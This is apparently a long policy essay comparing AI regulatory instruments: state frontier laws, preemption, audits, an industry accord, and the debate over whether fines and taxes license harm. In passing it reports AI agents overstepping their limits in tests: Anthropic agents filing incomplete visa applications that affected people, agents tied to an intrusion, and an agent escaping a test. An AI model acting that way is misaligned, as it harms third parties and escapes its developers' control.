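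CCIA has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this, about 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and most of the sum would disappear if preemption did not speed up adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these cover all kinds of subjects, so its analysis provides very little information about the cost of the three frontier laws.

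Those laws are similar enough that a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, reporting within 72 hours satisfies both. The burden would grow if a dozen states each required their own audit, with different standards and auditors. Small businesses would mostly avoid this burden because they don't train models above the compute threshold.

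State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety, but he objects to any long freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The gap in SB 53's reporting duty was exposed within seven months, which supports his point.

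A federal floor would address most of these objections, though it would give the industry less uniformity. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required a report on every loss of control within 15 days, and a state required one within 24 hours but only when somebody was injured. The state's deadline would be stricter but its coverage narrower, so a court could reasonably find either law more protective. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing laws one duty at a time.

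### Europe's different order

The European Union legislated on frontier models without first trying voluntary commitments. The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. The final agreement that December imposed legal duties instead, and a voluntary Code of Practice followed later.

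This is the reverse of the order that Doern and Wilson expected. Europe still introduced force gradually, though, because the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

In the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave a general explanation for Europe's preference. The EU has a small budget and little power to tax, so it makes policy mainly through regulation, whose costs fall on the companies that must comply. This explanation fits the AI Act well, and it suggests that a government's choice of instrument may depend more on its powers than on how coercive it wants to be.

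### Why these instruments won

Legal power also most clearly explains why the EU has no AI tax. The AI Act needed a qualified majority in the Council, or 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Articles 113 and 115 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require unanimity to harmonise taxes. Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, could block a token tax on its own, but not a safety mandate. In 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% tax on digital companies' revenue, but a few governments, including Ireland's and Sweden's, blocked it. Member states can still impose such taxes individually.

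California has a weaker barrier to new taxes. Under Article XIII A of its constitution, a bill that raises any taxpayer's state tax needs two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 41 and 21. When SB 53 passed, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats, enough to pass a tax, but seven defections in the Assembly would have defeated it. The constitution does not treat charges for the reasonable cost of inspections and audits as taxes, so California could adopt a fee like New York's by a simple majority.

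Congress's voting rules make levies easier to pass than audit duties. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass taxes by a simple majority, but it generally excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Senate Democrats could in principle pass Casar's tax without any Republican votes, while an audit duty would need at least four. Trump could veto either one. The voting rules therefore don't explain why the leading federal safety bills rely on audits and orders.

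A shortage of expert staff explains more about the form of these mandates. Legislatures can copy a reporting duty from another state and send the reports to an existing office. They can also use private auditors to require checks without hiring many inspectors. Fiefia said Utah's legislators were looking for a way to require audits without expanding government.

But private auditors have the same problem if nobody knows what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that one proposed federal framework relied on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors. Schruers likewise wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one. This is reasonable, but waiting for a perfect standard would also benefit companies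 that don't want to be audited.

Companies have shifted their positions as the risks have become harder to deny. After opposing SB 1047, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require independent evaluations, preempt some state laws and let the government block a model, according to a Politico report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline that includes risk assessments before training and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams'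 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, observed in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. These instruments have also progressed furthest. The companies may have influenced legislatures' choice, or they may have accepted what they expected to happen anyway. A company's support for a policy is more informative when the policy goes against its commercial interests. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own products, while a single national rule would save the company money.

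Some networks of people promote a particular policy instrument across many problems. In a 2014 study of emissions trading, Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons called these networks "instrument constituencies". Members include researchers, consultants and officials whose ideas, careers or income are tied to the instrument, and who help develop it and look for places to use it.

Independent verification of AI seems to be acquiring such a constituency. California's SB 813 came from Fathom and uses the same term as the FRONTIER Act, "independent verification organisations". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and its US policy director praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. This doesn't show that audits are a bad idea or that their supporters are insincere. But people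 who specialise in an instrument are likely to overlook the alternatives, even though they often understand that instrument best.

Safety levies have no comparable network. The main supporters of AI taxes care about jobs, public revenue and the cost of data centres. This may better explain why nobody in Congress, where voting rules would favour a tax, has introduced a charge on risky tests.

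## Whether instruments have political effects apart from their aims

Lascoumes and Le Galès argue that policy instruments such as audits, taxes and reporting duties are not neutral, because each one contains a theory of how the state and its citizens relate and has effects that do not depend on its official aim. Legislators usually defend an instrument by what it will achieve, and Lascoumes and Le Galès argue that this leaves out much of the politics.

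### The theory inside an instrument

A legislature that wants safer frontier models might choose between a licence and a disclosure duty. A licence requires officials who can judge a model, whereas disclosure leaves that judgment to customers, journalists and courts. By choosing one, the legislature takes a position on who should judge models, even if its members discussed only safety.

The claim that instruments have political effects apart from their aims is a strong one, and the support for it comes mostly from case studies in other fields. In one, French officials in the 1960s devised a method for measuring growth in civil servants' pay across the state's whole wage bill. According to Philippe Bezès, whose research Lascoumes and Le Galès summarise, this method gradually became a way of holding down public spending, and hardly anybody noticed. Its reliability later caused trouble too,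 because governments had come to depend on it.

Lascoumes and Le Galès also suggest that governments talk so much about instruments because people agree more easily on methods than on goals. Talking about methods can let opponents cooperate for a while, but it can also let a government hide a disputed goal behind a technical debate. The wide support for auditing frontier developers could be an example of either. A company that wants to build ever more capable models and a campaigner who wants to stop it can both favour an audit, because an audit doesn't settle which of them is right.

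### Inertia, pictures and causes

Inertia means that an instrument, once in place, resists outside pressure, including political change. Even its critics end up working with it, as early opponents of official statistics did in nineteenth-century debates about social conditions.

The threshold of 10^26 operations seems to have had political effects apart from its aim. Legislators copied it into the California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act after the Biden executive order that introduced it was revoked. Europe has kept its own, lower threshold. The leading developers sell much the same models on both sides of the Atlantic, so differences between the models can't explain the gap, but different attitudes to risk might.

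Convenience would explain much of this even if the instrument had no political effect of its own. A shared definition saves drafting time, and developers would rather count operations in one way than in five. Inertia becomes the better explanation only if legislators keep the number after it has stopped identifying the models they worry about. So far the record is mixed. Illinois changed which computation counts but kept the number. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so California will soon have to justify its figure or amend it. The FRONTIER Act would deliberately create some inertia by banning any lowering of its thresholds.

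An instrument also shapes how people see what it regulates, because it sorts events into categories that people then treat as facts. A disclosure law leads people to see the problem as missing knowledge, which the developer has and the public and the state lack. That only partly fits the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI itself took days to connect its agents to the intrusion.

The reporting categories probably matter more than the general picture. California's emergency office decided that the breach was not a reportable incident, so the state's yearly summary need not count it, and anyone who relied only on that summary would think 2026 was calmer than it was. The choice of agency also suggests what kind of danger AI poses. California sends its reports to the office that handles earthquakes and wildfires, which implies that AI accidents are rare disasters. New York has put its AI office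 in the department that supervises banks and insurers, as if accidents were a normal risk of a business that needs constant supervision.

But California's officials have not come to see AI purely as an information problem. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state recommended safety and security standards. Officials who held that view would have asked only for more information.

Finally, an instrument can favour one explanation of a problem by determining which variables people measure and rank. Lascoumes and Le Galès give the example of recorded crime statistics. Some 20 years of debate over these figures repeatedly produced an account linking youth, violence and immigrant districts, which police, courts and politicians found very hard to abandon once they had accepted it.

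Representative Greg Casar's proposed token tax could do something similar for AI. Because the rate would rise with unemployment, people would argue about AI companies each month when the jobs figures came out, whatever had caused the layoffs. The tax also implies that the problem is companies not sharing their gains. The amount owed would not depend on whether an AI agent had escaped during a test.

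That account of causes comes from Casar's design, not from levies in general. A charge on each risky test would suggest that careless testing is the cause, and New York's fee implies little beyond the cost of running an office. Lascoumes and Le Galès themselves question whether all taxes have the same meaning. If the effects depend so much on the details, their thesis gives a legislator less help in choosing between a mandate, a levy and an information duty than it first seems to. Congress hasn't passed the token tax, so nobody can observe whether it would change how people explain unemployment.

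The causation may also run the other way. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell about AI determine what the law covers. For example, in 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American commentators and then officials described a new Cold War, which made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. In this case, officials' view of the problem came before the instruments. Similarly, legislators who already believed that AI companies were keeping too much of the gains would choose a levy, and a later observer might wrongly conclude that the levy had produced the belief.

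### Tools judged by results

The older and more common view is functional. It holds that instruments are a government's tools and that what matters is which one best serves the aim. The economic models of Weitzman and Shavell follow this approach, as do most proposals for regulating frontier AI. Lascoumes and Le Galès describe the view mainly to criticise it, but its supporters have a good answer. If a threshold outlives its usefulness, or a reporting duty misses an important kind of accident, an evaluator can count that defect among the instrument's results.

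The answer works as long as the evaluator can see the side effects, but sometimes the instrument determines what there is to see. If officials judged SB 53 by the number of critical safety incidents, they would be relying on a category that the law itself defines, and a narrow definition would make the law look successful by lowering the count.

The two views lead to different predictions. If instruments are only tools, we would expect a legislature to replace one that performs badly, and two states with the same aim to describe the problem the same way even if they use different instruments. If Lascoumes and Le Galès are right, we would expect legislatures to keep instruments that perform badly, and the two states to come to describe the problem differently.

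California and Illinois will offer a rough test after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The same companies operate in both states, and news of the same accidents will reach both. If Illinois legislators came to worry mostly about whether developers follow their plans, while California legislators worried about what developers conceal, differences in the industry could not explain the divergence. A researcher would have to compare the debates before and after the laws passed, since Illinois legislators may have chosen audits because they were already worried about whether developers follow their plans.

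A survey experiment would avoid this difficulty. Researchers could describe the same accident to all participants, tell randomly assigned groups that the government responded with a tax, an audit or a disclosure duty, and then ask what went wrong. If answers differed between the groups, that would show that the instrument affects how people see the problem, though not that the effect lasts or extends to legislators.

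Lascoumes and Le Galès wrote that four case studies did not yet allow them to generalise. *Exploring Governance in a Multi-Level Polity* applies their approach to the European Union and credits it with uncovering hidden dimensions of how policy develops there. But cases chosen to demonstrate an approach are seldom a hard test of it.

### Policies that mainly reassure

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that regulatory laws often reassure the general public while giving the tangible benefits to organised groups. The public is large, poorly organised and badly informed about details, so news of government action tends to calm it. Companies with money at stake keep watching budgets, appointments and enforcement after the public has lost interest. Edelman's examples included American antitrust law, which he described as sternly worded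 but weakly enforced.

A law can be weak by accident or by mistake, but in Edelman's account reassurance helps to keep it weak, because a calm public stops pressing for anything better. This claim can be tested, since it implies that public demand for action should fall after a symbolic policy even though the danger has not.

### The White House Accord

The most obvious candidate in AI policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed with six technology executives on 29 September 2026. (His administration now uses "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence.) The Accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The dates in the table come from a 3 December meeting between officials and the companies, reported by Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on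 Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
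| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls operate as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as it stands.

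The accord's stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", a phrase quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Zuckerberg explained the basic idea in nearly the same words, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). This wording closely fits Edelman's argument, although the public may turn out to have good reason for its confidence.

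"As intended" is an odd standard for public policy, because the intention is the developer's. A model that put thousands of people out of work might be operating as intended. As in Illinois, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's controls are strict enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government.

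On the day it was signed, the Accord mainly served the symbolic function, one of three that Lascoumes and Le Galès attribute to laws, by showing a president and an industry willing to act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Accord also set values to some extent, by making each company responsible for its own technology and treating public trust as worth protecting. It had little practical function because it had no deadlines or supervisor. Strictly speaking, the Accord is an agreement in Lascoumes and Le Galès's classification, and they complained that people rarely consider what should happen when a party breaks such an agreement.

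An executive order issued the same day was more purely symbolic. It told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, imposes nothing on companies and has no penalties. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), only 9% preferred the new term, while 53% preferred the old one. The order could still have practical consequences, because it gave officials 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress adopted one, it could change which products existing AI laws cover.

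The administration has since added some substance to the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has a working group on the Accord. The force is also developing a system for companies to report breaches. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

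The task force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that officials had told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. So the government put some pressure on one company without a new law, though after the harm had occurred.

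Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the task force would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department unit that pursues foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. That unit therefore does not address a developer's failure to contain its own tests.

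The December dates make the Accord more useful in practice, because by early January anybody should be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor, whereas a promise of "robust" controls is almost impossible to check from outside. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The audited firms will therefore help decide what an audit measures.

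The Accord has not obviously calmed the public, if that was its purpose. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), published nine days after the signing, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% supported more regulation, up six points from December 2025, as did 61% of Republicans. Neither poll measures the Accord's effect, and demand for regulation might have risen further without it. Still, the polls show little sign of the quiet that Edelman's theory predicts. One reason may be that his theory assumes the public hears little after a law passes, whereas the news kept reporting new incidents in 2026.

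### When a promise acquires force

Defenders of the Accord can reply that a signal sometimes changes conduct without legal force of its own. Arnold & Porter list several ways this could happen. If a company breaks a public promise, regulators or private plaintiffs can accuse it of deception, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act if a listed company has misled its investors. Customers can write the commitments into their contracts. Courts and insurers may come to treat the commitments as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. Legislators can also copy them, and the Accord itself says this may make sense "over time".

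Facebook's privacy promises did come to have legal consequences. No general federal privacy law required the company to tell users they could keep their information private, but it told them so, and in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceiving them. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, rather than for the original deception.

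In frontier AI, a voluntary promise has already become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, California's SB 53 made publication compulsory for the largest developers. The promise gave legislators existing frameworks to work from, although they might have created the duty anyway.

The chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. After the Bhopal disaster, the main American trade association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using Toxics Release Inventory data and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. At the time the programme had no compulsory outside certification and no explicit penalties, so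 a company could share in the industry's improved reputation without doing much to earn it.

The Accord provides for an external auditor, which is an advantage over early Responsible Care. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody can embarrass or sue a company over findings the board keeps private. Common standards may also be slow to appear, because companies that agree on them risk antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

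The FTC could respond to a broken promise with a binding order, as it did with Facebook. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he would be accusing a company of breaking an agreement that his own task force is trying to make work. State attorneys general don't have this conflict, and California's suit against OpenAI already relies on the company's public statements about safety.

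## Whether a tax permits what a mandate condemns

A government can forbid a company to dump mercury in a lake, or charge it for every kilogram it dumps. Some philosophers and political scientists think the choice matters even if the same amount of mercury ends up in the lake. In their view, a government that bans the dumping declares it wrong, while one that charges for it makes it something a company may buy. Part of this argument is a claim about how people react, which researchers have tested in experiments.

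### A licence to do harm

In a 1981 study, the political scientist Steven Kelman examined how congressional staff, environmentalists and industry representatives reacted to the idea of pollution charges. The Democratic staff and many of the environmentalists argued mostly about values, and could accept that a charge would reduce pollution while still objecting to what it implied. Economists tended to take the phrase "licence to pollute" as a prediction that companies would pay and keep polluting as before, and they had little patience with it.

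Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared pollution charges to the payments by which medieval sinners bought remission from the church. The church had no right to sell forgiveness, which sinners were supposed to earn by repenting, and a state may likewise have no right to sell permission to damage nature. The philosopher Michael Sandel bases his version of the objection on the difference between fines, which "register moral disapproval", and fees, which are simply prices (quoted in Heutel and Kelleher 2024, *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*). On this view, a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and regards the fine as the cost of convenience has mistaken a fine for a fee.

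Sandel also fears that people who can buy their way out of a duty will stop seeing it as a shared sacrifice. He has since softened his view of carbon trading because, unlike littering, emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself. Everybody emits it by breathing, and only excessive emissions are objectionable.

Economists reply that if the lake is equally clean either way, the cheaper method leaves more money for other purposes. Blinder (1987), in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, explains why they expect emission fees to cost less than compulsory limits. A tax also raises revenue that the government can pay to the people who live by the lake. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects the main moral objections, including the complaint that charges favour the rich.

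The government can keep the money, which weakens the point about compensation. Economists often count a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Heutel, an economist, and Kelleher, a philosopher, know of no moral philosopher who accepts that test.

A better reply is that mandates license harm too. A rule that allows ten tonnes of a pollutant permits the first ten tonnes free of charge, while a tax usually applies from the first tonne. Critics tend to compare a tax with a complete ban, so they are comparing a lenient policy with a strict one as much as one instrument with another. Heutel and Kelleher suggest that a polluter who pays may have met its civic duty, provided the policy works and shares the burdens fairly. They find it telling that both Goodin and Sandel end up worrying about how prices affect later decisions, such as how strict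 a target the public will demand, and this worry can be checked against evidence.

### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The six centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

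The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine ended | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high when they no longer did.

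On one explanation, which supports Sandel, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, so they bought as much as they wanted without guilt. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add that people keep treating something they have once bought as a commodity, even when it becomes free.

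Their other explanation is about information rather than morality. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could only guess what would happen if they came late too often, and thought the centre might expel their child. Parents learned from the fine that the owner was mild and that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Lateness rose gradually over several weeks, which is consistent with parents testing the limits, and ending the fine gave them no reason to think the owner had become stricter. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

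They also warned against generalising from a small fine. The fine was ten shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and they accepted that a large enough charge would reduce lateness.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, found a similar result. It again used ten centres, with a fine in six, but this time recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose when the fine was introduced and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before, which fits poorly with the guilt explanation, because those parents presumably felt the least guilt to begin with.

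Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found the opposite in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, where they described similar situations to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and their moral views of lateness did not shift in the way the original explanation implied. But people may not predict their own behaviour well, especially when it is slightly embarrassing.

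In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of 40%. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the delay and with the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child. The study compares only two years in one town, so it cannot show which of these features mattered. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation well, since parents in Asnières knew they could lose their child's place as well as money.

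### Whether a price removes the stigma

None of these studies tested whether the public sees a harm as less bad when the government taxes it. Kim (2023) did, in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, with a representative sample of more than 2,300 Americans. Each participant read about malzene, an invented pollutant, and was randomly told that the government had done nothing, set a limit, imposed a tax, or issued tradable permits under a cap. Participants then rated how harmful and how morally bad the pollution was.

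The results were precise enough to rule out any reduction in stigma from the tax compared with the limit, and any reduction of more than about two points out of 100 from the permits. When a company had obeyed the rules, 44% of participants still called it a morally bad actor under the limit, compared with 58% under the tax and 65% under the permits.

Kim's exploratory analysis suggests that two effects may have cancelled each other out. People who read about a limit had a stronger impression that the government considered malzene immoral, as Kelman and Sandel would expect. But people who read about a tax or permits were more likely to think the government should do more, and those who thought so tended to judge the pollution more harshly. About 82% said that markets in pollution were wrong. The critics therefore seem to be right that many people dislike paying for pollution, but wrong that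 charging for it makes people condemn it less.

The experiment measured reactions to a single short text. A tax might slowly make people indifferent over 20 years, and no survey of this kind could detect that. The results also do not affect Goodin's point that a government may have no right to sell the permission, whatever the public thinks.

### Tax, offset or penalty

The name of a payment has a clearer effect on whether people accept it. In experiments published in 2010, the psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber asked Americans to choose between two airline tickets. The more expensive ticket included a charge to fund cuts in carbon dioxide. All participants read the same explanation, except that it called the charge a "carbon tax" for some and a "carbon offset" for others. The table shows, by party, how many of the 337 participants chose the more expensive ticket.

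| Party | Called an offset | Called a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

The label hardly affected support among Democrats, but support among Republicans fell by more than half. When participants listed their thoughts, those with a low opinion of taxes tended to begin with reasons for buying the cheaper ticket, and people who began with those reasons usually chose it. In an earlier experiment in the series, the label also changed support for making the charge compulsory, but less than it changed the choice of product.

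The name mattered to American judges as well, in a case about health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have insurance or make a payment with their income tax. Congress called the payment a penalty, and President Obama had denied that it was a tax. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), a majority of the Supreme Court concluded that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not allow it to order people to buy insurance, but the Court upheld the payment as a tax by five votes to four.

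The Court used the payment's label to decide whether it could hear the case yet, and its substance to decide the constitutional question. A federal statute generally bars lawsuits against a tax until somebody has paid it, but Congress had called this payment a "penalty", so the Court could hear the case at once. On the constitutional question, Chief Justice John Roberts considered how the payment worked. The tax authority collected it, it was usually far below the price of insurance, and it didn't depend on whether anybody had knowingly done wrong. Officials expected about four million people a year to pay instead of buying insurance. Roberts doubted that Congress had meant to make outlaws of them, and he read the law as allowing people to comply by paying.

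That reasoning is close to the licence argument, except that here the licence saved the law. It also let Republicans attack the payment as a tax, which the president had said it was not. In 2017 Congress reduced the payment to zero in a tax bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

The constitutional lesson matters less for federal AI policy, because training and selling models is commercial activity that Congress can regulate directly, without disguising a ban as a tax. In the states, a charge's name and substance can both matter. California, for example, has different voting rules for taxes and regulatory fees. The political lesson applies at both levels. A charge on developers might attract more Republican votes if it were called a "safety fee" or a "risk contribution" rather than a "token tax", even if companies paid the same amount.

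### From parents to companies

The guilt explanation applies poorly to large companies, and less well than the other explanation does. Unlike a parent, a company has no conscience for a payment to ease, and its finance department already treats payments as costs. But its employees do have consciences, and some AI researchers joined their companies because they worry about the technology. They might refuse to help with an illegal test but go along with a taxed one, though nobody seems to have studied this.

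The explanation based on information carries over to companies much better. Gneezy and Rustichini's model of it assumes perfectly rational and selfish people, which describes a company better than it does a parent. A company's lawyers will look up the maximum penalty before the company acts, and if the maximum is low, they learn that the regulator, like the owner in the model, is mild.

Evidence about polluting companies does not suggest that charges usually backfire. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell after the United States introduced tradable permits for power stations in 1990. Kim cites a review by Green (2021), which found that carbon prices had generally cut emissions, though only by 0–2% a year. Those reductions are disappointing, but in Haifa the behaviour being charged for had doubled.

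Parents in Haifa also knew that the centre would notice if they were late, whereas a developer may hope that nobody will notice a skipped test. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a test it promised in its safety framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so the developer gains $4 million even if the state is certain to catch it. If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the saving. To a company that cares only about money, a capped fine is therefore a price, and usually a low one. Penalties that grow with revenue, like the European Union's, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

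In law, however, a fine still differs from a price, because a company that is fined has broken the law and may have to stop what it was fined for. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors also breach their duty to the company if they knowingly have it break the law, even when doing so is profitable, but they can decide that a tax is worth paying without breaching any duty.

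The cap matters most if developers face no other sanction. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, but OpenAI turned out to be exposed to worse, because California sued it under older laws. If Congress displaced such suits and left only a capped penalty, developers would learn that the penalty was the worst that could happen to them, as parents in Haifa learned from the note on the bulletin board. The power to suspend or withdraw a model provides a sanction beyond the fine, as exclusion did in Asnières.

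### Charging for dangerous training

Whether people would see a levy on AI as a licence to do wrong probably depends on what the state charges for. Sandel concedes that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, and the same is true of training a model, so a tax on tokens, revenue or electricity does not license a wrong. A mandate with a compute threshold is arguably more permissive than a levy, since it does not apply to a developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations, while a levy could apply to every operation.

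A charge for training a model that might help to kill many people is different. In the earlier example, the developer owed $10 million for a training run with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. To an economist, this is the correct price of the risk. Goodin would ask who gave the state the right to sell permission to impose it. The people at risk have not agreed, many of them live in other countries, and the dead cannot receive compensation. Kim's results suggest that voters would not think better of the developer for paying, and they might well be angry with the government for taking the money.

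It makes sense, then, for the state to forbid conduct it would not accept at any price, such as releasing a model that officials have found to give decisive help with biological weapons. A charge suits small, frequent risks whose harm can be repaired, where some amount is tolerable and the state can pay the victims. If lawmakers do want to tax riskier tests, they could follow Asnières by explaining whom the tests endanger, raising the charge steeply with the risk and keeping the power to stop a developer altogether.

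### A tax as a restraint on power

Supporters of AI taxes often see them as a sign of disapproval rather than permission. Ramzanali points out that governments have long taxed companies and fortunes to check concentrated economic and political power. On this view, a tax on a dominant AI company expresses disapproval of how much the company controls.

In the 1920s and 1930s many American states taxed chain stores at rates that rose with the number of shops, partly to protect independent shopkeepers. When the Supreme Court struck down part of Florida's version in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could use taxation to restrain the growth of giant corporations. Such taxes can also be abused. In 1934 Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers with large circulations, most of which opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state. The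 Court struck that tax down two years later. A tax that officials can aim at a few AI companies would also let them punish those that criticise the government.

How much a tax restrains a company depends on its rate. A company that pays 3% of its revenue in tax keeps its models, its data centres and nearly all its influence. Public ownership, which Ramzanali includes among his 34 options, would take more control from the founders but could give the state a stake in their success. Under Senator Sanders's proposal, a lasting 10% fall in the companies' value would eventually cut a $1,000 dividend to about $900. Voters who received that dividend would have a reason to oppose a safety rule that slowed the companies down.

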